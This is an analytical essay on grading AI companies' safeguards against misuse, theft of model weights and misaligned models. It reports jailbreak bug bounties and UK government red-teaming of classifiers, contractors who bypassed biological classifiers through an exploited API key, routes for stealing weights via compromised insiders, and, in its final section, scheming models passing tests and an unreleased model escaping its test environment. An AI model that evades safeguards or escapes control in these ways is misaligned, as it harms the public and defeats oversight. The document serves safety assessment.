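Google DeepMind's denial is harder to assess. In August 2025 the company said that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think might have dangerous biological capabilities, yet it placed the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro below even its alert threshold. It reasoned that the newer model gives accurate, usable information but not enough detail at the critical stages. Its evidence is much broader than the six multiple-choice tests it reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and includes open-ended questions and attempts by experts to obtain dangerous help. DeepMind may be right, but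 its conclusion relies on an overall expert judgement, and a grader should want an explanation when a company's newer model seems less dangerous than its older one.

### What the companies disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compared what four companies had published about the safeguards they began to rely on in 2025. Anthropic and, to a lesser degree, OpenAI had outlined a reasonable plan built around classifiers and given decent evidence that it worked, though neither had made a complete case for safety. DeepMind also used classifiers, but it did not specify whether they blocked dangerous answers or how often they failed. xAI said it had "filters" but didn't explain what they were.

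The table sets those findings beside the evidence on biological risk that the Future of Life Institute had gathered by 3 June 2026.

| Company | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Model may be dangerous; classifiers described, with decent evidence | Cannot rule out CB-1 for Claude Opus 4.7; applies protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| OpenAI | Model may be dangerous; classifiers described, with decent evidence | GPT-5.5 rated High; outside tests and a bug bounty for biology |
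| Google DeepMind | Model may be dangerous; almost no detail on safeguards | Gemini 3.1 Pro rated below the alert threshold; outside tests |
| xAI | Model may be dangerous; "filters" not explained | No risk level given for Grok 4.1 |
| Meta | Not compared | Muse Spark rated "high risk" without safeguards, "moderate or lower" with them |

Meta's entry is the clearest example of a company answering the first question and then arguing from its safeguards. By contrast, although xAI at least said in 2025 that its model might be dangerous, its report on Grok 4.1 gives test scores without stating what they imply. The Institute also found no procedure connecting xAI's thresholds to its release decisions.

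The Institute found no biological test results for the flagship models of DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, and no details of any such results for Z.ai's. These companies should get a low mark here, not a blank cell, because five competitors have published theirs.

### Classifiers and the weaker model behind them

Anthropic's June 2026 release is the best-documented case. The company offered the same model weights in two forms. It made Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, available to a small number of vetted partners, starting with organisations that defend important software. It released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, which it described at launch as deliberately strict and robust enough for general release. These safeguards cover cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities or use it to develop rival frontier models.

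The cyber safeguard has two stages. A probe screens all traffic by monitoring the model's internal activity. Anything it flags as suspicious goes to a separate language model trained as a classifier, which takes the probe's result into account when deciding whether to block the conversation. Because most requests stop at the probe, Anthropic can use a slower, more thorough classifier for the rest.

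When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, Anthropic's own apps send it to a weaker model, at that time Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user. The API returns a refusal with a reason, unless the developer has opted into the same rerouting. A tracker that tests only the chat app can therefore mistake an answer from Opus for one from Fable.

Rerouting protects people only to the extent that the second model is less dangerous. Anthropic ran Mythos 5 without safeguards in its cyber tests, which give some idea of the difference.

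| Test | What the score counts | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Attempts that produced a working attack on part of the browser | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench | Steps achieved towards attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets in which the model found a memory flaw | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| CyberGym | Known flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

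Sending a request to Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 removes most of the ability to turn a browser flaw into a working attack, but little of the ability to reproduce a known flaw. Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards, and Anthropic found that with them on, it was about as capable at cyber tasks as its predecessor. A grade for Fable 5 should depend partly on how good Opus 4.8's safeguards are.

Strict classifiers block a lot of harmless work. In 2025, a reader of Stein-Perlman's comparison described Claude Opus breaking off a reply about a fictional galactic empire, apparently because it had mentioned "biological monitoring". Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, reasoning that the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) announced a narrower classifier that reduced biology-related rerouting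 by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results now mostly reach Fable 5, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

Anthropic checked that the new classifier still "generally" fires on harmful requests, but gave no figure for how many it misses. Without that figure, an outsider cannot tell whether the classifier has become more accurate or just more lenient. Results from any test of the June biology classifier also stopped applying to the product on 7 August. A month later Anthropic changed the model too, again releasing it in two forms, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026).

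Exempting vetted users from some restrictions is the other way to reduce how much legitimate work strict blocking prevents. Anthropic has a verification programme for security professionals and another for life scientists, who get versions of its models with more permissive biology safeguards. A grader should treat these exemptions as part of the safeguard, and ask who checks the applicants and whether anyone monitors what they do once they have access.

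### How well the safeguards hold

A robustness figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was designed. In 2025 xAI reported that, even without its filters, its models answered 0% of harmful requests, or 1% when the user tried a jailbreak. Those figures depend on which requests xAI chose. Stein-Perlman pointed out that the model did not refuse direct questions about making sarin, a nerve agent, though xAI might have intended its safeguards to be narrow.

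The tests of Fable 5's cyber safeguards are much better documented. Anthropic wrote a set of realistic attack tasks that its older models could usually complete when nothing blocked them, so that if a model failed, the cause would be the safeguards and not a lack of skill. Anthropic distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one task from a universal jailbreak, which unlocks most or all tasks of that kind. The results below were current in early June 2026. Anthropic ran both bug bounties with the security company Gray Swan.

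| Test | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 with its final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | A jailbreak for single questions, later extended to some multi-step attacks; no reliable completion of long tasks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak; two that worked for one task each |
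| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| ExploitBench | Fable 5 | 410 runs, with no attempt to evade the safeguards | Classifiers fired in 407 |

The public bounty produced the most impressive number, but it is perhaps the least informative. Anthropic estimates that the 100,000 attempts took about 1,000 hours, or 36 seconds each. At the same pace, the private contest would have taken only 20 hours. A serious adversary would automate attacks, but participants could not. In the public contest, they also attacked a different model with its own version of the probe. Anthropic acknowledges all these limits except the short time per attempt.

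The British government's testers, who could use automated methods and had help from cybersecurity experts, got further in a few days. Anthropic concludes that breaking its cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That conclusion is reasonable for long attacks but too strong for single questions, where the testers succeeded within hours. The testers also warned against using the time they took as a measure of robustness or comparing it with times from their tests of other companies. A tracker can record what they achieved, but should not rank companies by how many hours the first jailbreak took.

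Anthropic expects the safeguards to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts, and promises to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public. A scorecard could usefully grade how long those updates take. After reading Anthropic's later Risk Report, Mowshowitz thought the British institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources. If so, Anthropic could meet its goal of making internal red-teaming better than its bug bounties and still miss many jailbreaks that the institute would find.

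The ExploitBench runs measured whether the classifiers detect an undisguised attack. They detected it in more than 99% of runs, but after 27 exchanges on average, so the model may have done useful work for an attacker before the block. All four results concern cyberattacks, so they don't show how well the biology classifier works.

### Traffic that never reached the classifier

In August 2025 Stein-Perlman thought some companies' safeguards looked adequate if they were switched on, but could not tell whether they were always on. A year later, Anthropic disclosed that between May 2025 and April 2026 its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and test models. Around 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

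The Next Web, reporting details from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, traces the failure to a marker meant for internal use. The marker switched off both blocking and the recording of suspicious conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers that Anthropic worries about.

Anthropic later used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything the contractors had written. The search marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from authorised attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and a random 30 of the authorised tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, although it depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed. But Anthropic concluded that other gaps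 of this kind are now more likely to exist, and it raised its estimate of the risk in February 2026 from very low to low.

In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. For about two weeks, they could use models including Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, without biological classifiers. Mowshowitz comments that someone who claims to have beaten a classifier may well have avoided it rather than defeated it. No number of attempts in a bug bounty would reveal such a route, because every participant starts with access that the classifiers cover.

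A grader should therefore ask for a list of everyone who can reach the model without the usual safeguards, including staff, contractors, vetted customers and users of other companies' cloud services. The grader should also check whether the company keeps enough records to find misuse later. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* explains that Anthropic requires 30 days' storage of all prompts and answers for these two models, even on other companies' platforms and for customers whose contracts had promised no storage. This reduces customers' privacy, but without stored traffic Anthropic can't repeat the kind of search it made of the contractors' conversations.

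Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this. A scorecard that only subtracts points for known failures would rank it below a company that has the same gap but never looked for it. It would be fairer to score the failure under coverage and the disclosure under transparency, and to give full marks for coverage only to companies that have shown how they checked for gaps.

### Trials with people and checks by outsiders

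The reviewers for the July 2026 Index found two gaps that affected even the highest-scoring companies. The first was that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the Institute graded. In such a trial, some people attempt a task with the model and others without it, and the difference in their results shows how much the model helps.

Six days after the Index stopped collecting evidence, Anthropic published results from small trials of Mythos 5. In one, seven chemists with doctorates used the model to plan a new chemical weapon on paper, while three others had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift, but a comparison group of three is too small to show how large it was.

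Another exercise tested whether the model could replace specialist knowledge. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist outscored all three teams with one. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model cancelled the specialists' advantage. The result fits that reading but isn't strong evidence for it, because teams without a specialist would take the top two places one time in five even if the two groups were equally good. DeepMind's report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro also includes preliminary results from an outside laboratory trial. The Index's criticism is right about the models it graded, but a few companies have begun this work.

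The second gap was in independent review. Almost no company lets an outsider audit its safety tests, and what outside testing exists is often not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute notes that DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay their testers, and that other companies say little about whether testers may publish freely. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". Another objected that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't explain how they choose which risks to test.

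Government testers partly fill this gap. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on evaluations that go back to November 2023. But Anthropic published the institute's findings on Fable 5 in its own system card, as interim results from testing still under way when the model came out. A tracker should give more credit for reports that testers publish themselves. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can also order an outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, but had not done so for the August report.

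### Whether API misuse is the easiest problem

Stein-Perlman considers misuse through the API much easier to prevent than harm from misaligned models or the theft of weights by states, and less important than either. One reason is that a company only has to avoid adding to the help that attackers can already get from stolen, published or badly protected models. Another is that the methods for preventing misuse are largely known. Stein-Perlman also expects everyone to notice serious misuse before it becomes catastrophic, and companies could then stop offering their models widely.

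The first of these reasons applies much less to whichever company has the best model. Anthropic says Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities not available anywhere else, so its safeguards have to withhold all of those capabilities. A company whose model is no better than one anyone can download for free has less to withhold. This is a good reason to grade the leading companies more strictly on API safeguards.

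Experience since 2025 partly supports the claim that the methods are known. Classifiers have made attacks much harder, and Anthropic has shown that it can narrow what they block after release. But Anthropic had to block nearly all of biology to launch Fable 5 when it did, and its worst known failure came from a configuration error that better classifiers would not have prevented.

There is some evidence that companies notice misuse early. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers abuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models from December 2025 to August 2026, including, according to the news outlet WDBO, attempts to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. Models can also be withdrawn quickly, as when the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5 within days of its release. However, that order came from a government, and for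 eleven months no classifier alerted Anthropic to suspicious conversations on its contractor platforms. Stopping access will not help much if the first unmistakable sign of misuse is an engineered epidemic.

The size of the risk is also disputed. For new biological weapons, Anthropic's August report estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-resourced group attempts one, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance that someone then uses the weapon within a decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. About ten such groups would produce the report's overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Mowshowitz thinks several of these figures are too low, especially the chance of accidental release, and adds that even 2% per decade would make the danger very important.

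Stein-Perlman's ranking still seems right, because a company can repair an API safeguard after an attack but can't take back stolen weights. AI Lab Watch's low scores for misuse prevention in July 2025 nonetheless suggest that even the easiest of the three problems was far from solved.

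## Grading protection against theft of model weights

Anyone with an account can test a company's filters, but nobody outside the company can lawfully try to steal its model weights without permission. Companies also have a good reason not to describe their defences in detail, since thieves would read the description too. A grader has to work mostly from what each company says, and can ask four questions about it:

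1. Which attackers does the company say it can stop?
2. Which attackers does it leave out?
3. What evidence does it give?
4. What could an outsider check?

A company's claim that its model weights are "secure" can't be graded unless the company specifies which attackers it can stop, because defenses that stop a lone hacker may not stop an intelligence agency.

### RAND's five levels

The usual scale for such claims comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop. RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) reports that many frontier developers now use this scale, though they may still score poorly on it. The team sizes and budgets below come from the summary of RAND's attacker classes in *Security Forecast*, part of AI 2027, a forecast of AI development.

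| Level | Attacker the system can probably stop | Typical resources | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers making untargeted attacks | — | — |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | — | — |
| SL3 | Criminal hacking groups, industrial spies and company insiders | About 10 experienced people | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | 4 |
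| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | 8 |

RAND built the scale from interviews with about 30 specialists in security and AI. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from tricking an employee out of a password to an armed break-in, and estimated how feasible each was for each class of attacker. It then assigned defences to each level according to what the attackers at that level could realistically do. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 must also have the defences required at SL1 and SL2.

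RAND warns that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. A company might have excellent software defences and still lose its weights because someone left a second copy on a less protected server. Averaging the marks for software, buildings, staff and suppliers would hide such a weakness, so for security it is better to report the lowest mark.

The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A claim to have reached SL4 is therefore less definite than a claim to SL2, and a grader should ask which measures the company has in mind. The scale can also become outdated, because it relies on RAND's estimates of what each class of attacker could do in 2024. If AI agents now let ten criminals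 do the work of an intelligence agency, the same defences deserve a lower level.

### How long SL4 and SL5 would take

In 2024 RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and warned that some of the work might take years. At SL5, a company keeps its weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve users. RAND thought even those copies needed hardware nobody had yet developed. It expected companies to need help from the national security community.

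SL4 also takes a long time to prepare for. At the most sensitive points, a company can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware, and it may have to change how it sets up its data centres. SL4 also relies on confidential computing, in which the hardware protects the weights even while the model is running. In mid-2024, RAND thought this was feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production.

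The later estimates are mostly targets. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, the RAND report's lead author, Sella Nevo, wrote in 2025 that the United States was still "years away" from being able to protect AI systems against hostile states. Nevo proposed a two-to-three-year government programme to develop the necessary tools, with small prototype facilities first and full-scale secure data centres afterwards, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a task force is working on a standard for SL5. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the task force's aim as making SL5 possible within three years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first version of such a standard, includes requirements that developers have to plan for years ahead.

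A company therefore cannot wait for a test to show that its model needs SL5 before starting work on the protection. RAND advises companies to get the lower levels working first, but to start early on any higher-level measures that take a long time. A grader should check whether a company's security plan includes those slow measures and whether work on them has begun.

### What the companies claimed in August 2025

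In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman judged four companies' claims soon after the companies said their models might help extremists make biological weapons. Stein-Perlman thought SL3 was the right security level for those models because criminals who stole the weights might publish them.

| Company | Claim in August 2025 | Stein-Perlman's view |
|---|---|---|
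| Anthropic | Protected against most attackers, including organised cybercrime groups and corporate spies | Adequate if true, but the standard excludes too many insiders |
| OpenAI | Has "sufficiently minimized" the risk; names no attackers | Probably slightly above SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | Has reached SL2 | Credible, but too low for its current models |
| xAI | Can stop a motivated attacker that is not a state | Very implausible |

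Google DeepMind's claim of SL2 security is the most believable in the table and the least ambitious. DeepMind gave no evidence for it, but few people would doubt that Google can stop opportunistic thieves. xAI claimed far more, also without evidence, and Stein-Perlman noted that even Google did not claim to be that secure. A scorecard needs separate marks for whether the claimed level is high enough and whether the claim is believable, because a single mark would reward either xAI for claiming a high level without evidence or DeepMind for making a believable claim to a low one.

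OpenAI's wording is the hardest to grade because it does not specify an attacker who could later be shown to have succeeded. "Slightly above SL2" is Stein-Perlman's guess. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk likewise put most companies between SL2 and SL3, but stressed that this was a personal estimate and that companies do not publish the information.

The companies have released much more capable models since these findings, so a tracker should check the newest documents from OpenAI, DeepMind and xAI before repeating the 2025 verdicts on them.

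### The insiders Anthropic left out

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard originally made an explicit exception for only one kind of employee, the "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insider, meaning someone whom a government has recruited or coerced. On 14 May 2025, days before ASL-3 came into force, Anthropic amended a footnote to extend the exception to all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders.

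Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defines "sophisticated" by access rather than by skill. The term covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. A new engineer with no skill at theft therefore counts as sophisticated if the job involves those systems.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's change log. For weapons of mass destruction, it was worried about many people using an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. Only a few employees might be able to steal the weights, so they would not change the risk much. For models that automate AI research, it was mainly concerned that a model might sabotage the company from inside, which would not require stealing the weights.

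Stein-Perlman objects that a company open to theft by many insiders is also open to theft by many outsiders, because outsiders can often hack an insider. An attacker might take over an engineer's laptop, wait for the engineer to log in and then request access to the weights under the engineer's identity. RAND reasons similarly, putting defences against insiders in SL3 partly because they also work against intruders posing as staff.

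Anthropic's argument about how many employees might steal the weights has another major weakness, because a single thief who publishes them can give everyone an unguarded model.

Still, the exclusion doesn't prove that a stolen employee login would be enough to reach the weights. Anthropic also requires a physical security key, an approved device and a second employee's consent. An intruder who already controls an engineer's approved laptop may get past the first two checks, but would still have to fool a colleague. The objection therefore weakens Anthropic's claim to stop organised criminals without showing that they could succeed.

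Stein-Perlman also suspects that Anthropic changed the standard because it could not meet the old one. Anthropic did not say so at the time, but in February 2026 it wrote that stopping sophisticated insiders and state attackers would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". That fits the suspicion but does not establish Anthropic's motive nine months earlier. A scorecard can avoid the question of motive by recording that the standard became easier days before it took effect. It should also not treat ASL-3 as equivalent to SL3, which by definition covers insiders.

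### Anthropic's claim in 2026

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic answered the grader's questions more fully than it had before. The company said it could protect ASL-3 weights against most non-state attackers, including cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Besides the insiders, it excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten other groups with state-level resources and the ability to invent new attacks.

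It also listed ten notable controls. Five of them have fairly close counterparts in RAND's benchmarks.

| Anthropic's control, February 2026 | Level at which RAND introduces a similar measure |
|---|---|
| Physical security keys for logging in | SL2 |
| A second employee's approval for access to weights | SL3 |
| Central logs with automatic detection of unusual activity | SL3 |
| Only approved software runs on employees' devices | SL4 |
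| Limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems | SL4, if enforced by hardware |

The limit on outgoing data works because frontier models are large. If data could leave at no more than 10 megabytes a second, copying two terabytes of weights would take over two days, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic does not publish its limit, and it describes a restriction in the network, while RAND specifies one in hardware for SL4.

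Each level requires its full set of measures, so a company with only a few from SL4 has not reached SL4. The list also describes controls without testing them. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for attacks by an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and permission to act as an insider. A summary of such a test would be much stronger evidence than a list of ten more controls. It could cover who the testers were, what access they started with and whether they reached the weights, without revealing their methods.

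A grader can also check whether a lab carried out its older plans. In October 2024 Anthropic planned to plant fake model weights as bait for intruders and to sweep its premises for hidden surveillance devices. Neither measure is among the ten controls of 2026. Anthropic may well have adopted both without saying so, since bait works better when thieves don't know about it, but an auditor could confirm this privately.

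Anthropic's security needs grew quickly during 2026. In a risk report on Mythos Preview, the company disclosed errors in several of its processes, including security, and said that the same level of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in early April, after the security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were running large numbers of AI agents on the company's systems.

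Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. It set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and made internal services verify each other's identity. It also reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. This last change is directly relevant to the insider exclusion, because it leaves an attacker fewer insiders to hack or bribe.

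Anthropic gave no numbers for that reduction, though it could probably do so safely. Some of RAND's specialists insisted that a few dozen people at most should have access, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable. Even a rough figure, such as "fewer than 50" or "several hundred", would help an outsider judge how much the exclusion matters.

### Plans for stronger security

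Protection against theft by states matters most for models that can speed up AI research. Stein-Perlman argues that if such a model is easy to steal, its developer cannot slow down for safety without risking being overtaken by whoever stole it. In August 2025, none of the four companies seemed on track to prevent such theft.

Google DeepMind's framework recommended levels only up to SL4, and SL4 only for AI that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. The company presented these levels as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption might depend on what others did. Nevo criticised it for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, because SL2 does not cover criminal groups or insiders. OpenAI intended to write a standard higher than its current security but had not yet done so. Nevo found no concrete security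 measures or benchmarks in OpenAI's commitments for models that raise the risk of biological or chemical terrorism. xAI had published nothing about future security.

Of the four labs, only Anthropic said it wanted to stop states from stealing model weights, and it attached that promise to the planned ASL-4. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic instead recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate research. For models that could replace weapons experts, Anthropic itself promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. A grader should therefore not credit Anthropic with a plan to reach SL4.

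For models that automate research, Anthropic wants developers to show that theft will not help even groups backed by top-tier states to cause a catastrophe, but the SL4 security it recommends falls short of that goal. By RAND's definitions, SL4 stops most of those states' routine operations, but stopping the ones they care about most requires SL5. Anthropic explains that security should match the strongest likely attackers outside a credible international safety regime. By that reasoning, SL4 might be enough if the most capable states had joined such a regime, but no such regime exists.

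Anthropic's recommendation on insiders is far stricter than its own ASL-3 standard. It recommends that developers guard against malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, while ASL-3 leaves out insiders with far less power. The two are consistent because the recommendation concerns more dangerous models, but the gap shows how much work remains.

Stein-Perlman does not think one company should adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful rivals would gain ground. If SL5 is too costly, Stein-Perlman would like a company to be clearly more secure than its competitors, be ready to prove it, say openly that the race makes everyone's security inadequate, and try to arrange for companies to improve together. A tracker could grade all four without seeing any secret defences.

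### Anthropic's research projects

Anthropic does promise, on its own account, to research "unprecedented levels" of security through what it calls moonshot projects. It reports on them in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. By 2 April 2026 it had begun two. One was a mock research environment with extreme security, to test how well staff could work in it. The other, then called provable inference, was a way to check that a model's answers came from a particular set of weights.

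On 5 May Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that the same people could work on ordinary security improvements first. It also said that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. This is discouraging for SL5, which depends on such networks.

On 19 October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the first project and all of the second:

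- **Secure research environment.** Staff built prototypes of the company's main workflows under extreme security and ran real workloads to measure the cost in productivity. They also studied which systems would take longest to change before the company could work without an outside connection. They did not concentrate on matching physical security. Anthropic has listed the controls it would need and has begun putting them into use, and it plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.
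- **Inference verification**, the new name for provable inference. A prototype now checks outputs on Anthropic's production systems. As part of the work, Anthropic began to sign all its internal traffic of model outputs cryptographically, and this has already exposed one rare, harmless fault.

The productivity measurements may be the most useful result, because RAND's specialists disagreed most about security measures that would slow staff down. Other companies could learn from the figures if Anthropic published them. Inference verification helps mainly against tampering. It could reveal that someone had swapped in a different model, but not that someone had copied the weights, because copying doesn't change the model's answers.

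A grader can give Anthropic credit for finishing most of this research but not for reaching a higher security level, since a prototype does not protect the weights in everyday use. Anthropic's remaining headline security goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. In October it added the physical security of its data centres and the security of the machines it runs directly, as it builds more of its own facilities. An outsider who cannot see the whole list cannot tell whether the unfinished items are minor.

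### Why AI Lab Watch gave every company 5% or less

AI Lab Watch's category for extreme security assessed companies' preparation for the most capable attackers rather than their present defences. In July 2025 almost every company was bound to fail, because SL5 was not yet possible, DeepMind's plans stopped at SL4, and OpenAI and xAI had no written standard for future security. Anthropic had promised protection from states, but Stein-Perlman thought that without a plan the promise was no better than "trust us".

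DeepMind's score of 5%, against Anthropic's 3%, therefore does not mean that its weights were harder to steal. A month later Anthropic was claiming protection from organised criminals, while DeepMind was claiming only SL2. A tracker could prevent this misunderstanding with two columns, one for the attackers a company can stop now and one for its preparations against states. Anthropic's prototypes would probably earn it a few more points in the second column today.

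### What a break-in to business systems would reveal

Suppose intruders use a flaw in a supplier's software to get into an AI company's business systems and read salary records and internal messages. The company then says that nobody reached its model weights.

A breach of a company's business systems does not by itself justify a lower mark for weight security. A company can separate environments of different sensitivity so that an intruder in one cannot easily move to another, as Anthropic says it does. But an intrusion that does not reach the weights is only weak evidence that this separation works, because the intruder may not have tried to reach them. A grader would need to know what the intruder attempted and what stopped them.

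The break-in would be stronger evidence about suppliers. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires suppliers to be as secure as the company itself, so a grader should doubt a claim to SL3 until the company shows that it has fixed the weakness. The intruders' identity would also matter. A break-in by a small criminal group would cast some doubt on a promise to stop such groups, but one by an intelligence agency would be little evidence against a promise limited to criminals.

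The information the intruders read could also help a later thief. Salary records show who works at a company and who might be open to a bribe, and internal messages can help an attacker impersonate a colleague. At Anthropic, that would make the insider exclusion more important, since the protection from the second employee's approval depends on how well that employee can spot a fake request.

Messages may themselves be worth stealing, because they can contain the methods and know-how that make AI systems better. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers these insights, which are also spread across code, documents and people's memories. Some can be passed on in a short conversation, so a limit on outgoing data that would catch terabytes of weights would miss them. RAND lists 44 ways to steal such insights and proposes a separate set of five levels for protecting them. A scorecard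 that covers only weights would give full marks to a company that protected its model but let the methods for building its next one be stolen.

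## Grading plans for models with wrong goals

Plans for misalignment are the hardest part of a scorecard to grade. They deal with a model that works against its developer, while API safeguards and security keep a dangerous model away from people who would misuse it. A misaligned model may behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, and the worst damage may come from a model that only the company's own staff can use.

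A good test result means little unless the test can catch a model that is trying to pass it. Suppose a grader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming. A harmless model passes a behavioural test 99% of the time, and a scheming model, which often recognises the test, passes 90% of the time. After a pass, the chance of scheming falls only to about 9%. If schemers passed just 10% of the time, it would fall to about 1%. Companies can report how often their model passes, but they have no settled way to find out how often a scheming model would. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the companies' alignment tests.

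Outsiders also rarely get to test a model before its release. Stein-Perlman is particularly worried that a powerful misaligned model in use inside the company might hack the data centre or otherwise get past its safeguards. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Nobody with only a public account could have discovered that problem, because the model was not available to them.

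One response is to assess the company instead of the model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR (2026) later argued in a progress report that doing such assessments periodically was a much more promising way to assess misalignment than examining a single model at its public release. A tracker that revises its misalignment grade only when a company releases something could miss months of internal use.

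A tracker grading a plan has to find out what triggers it, what the company must show, what evidence would count against safety, and who outside the company sees the argument.

### The written plans

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compares four companies' plans as they stood in August 2025. Anthropic's plan had the clearest trigger. Once a model could "fully automate" the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, Anthropic would write an affirmative case, an argument that the model was safe enough. The case would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to "acceptable levels". It would include evidence on the model's capabilities and alignment, and on safeguards such as monitoring.

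That passage lists what the case should contain, but Anthropic did not define an acceptable level or say what finding would make the case fail. An earlier version of the policy called for a "strong" affirmative case, with accountability for the reasoning and the implementation. It also promised more precise requirements once models could do software tasks of two to eight hours. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic was doing good work on misalignment and could have written a somewhat more convincing plan.

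Google DeepMind's plan was good in the abstract, but Stein-Perlman did not find it credible without more detail, given how little the company had shared about its other safeguards. OpenAI promised "safeguards against a misaligned model" but did not make clear what would trigger them, and its list of acceptable arguments included both reasonable and confused ones. xAI planned to measure how often its model lied or flattered users in certain situations and, if necessary, to train or instruct it to be more honest.

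| Company | Plan in August 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Affirmative case once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Publishes Risk Reports with a long section on misalignment |
| Google DeepMind | Sound in outline, with little detail | Framework now covers misalignment and internal use; unclear who could halt a deployment independently of executives |
| OpenAI | Ambiguous trigger and a mixed list of arguments | Wants safety documentation before frontier training continues; reviews models between stages |
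| xAI | Honesty tests, followed by training or new instructions | No evidence of a meaningful safety team |

The 2026 entries for DeepMind and xAI come from the Future of Life Institute's July Index, so a grader should check for later changes.

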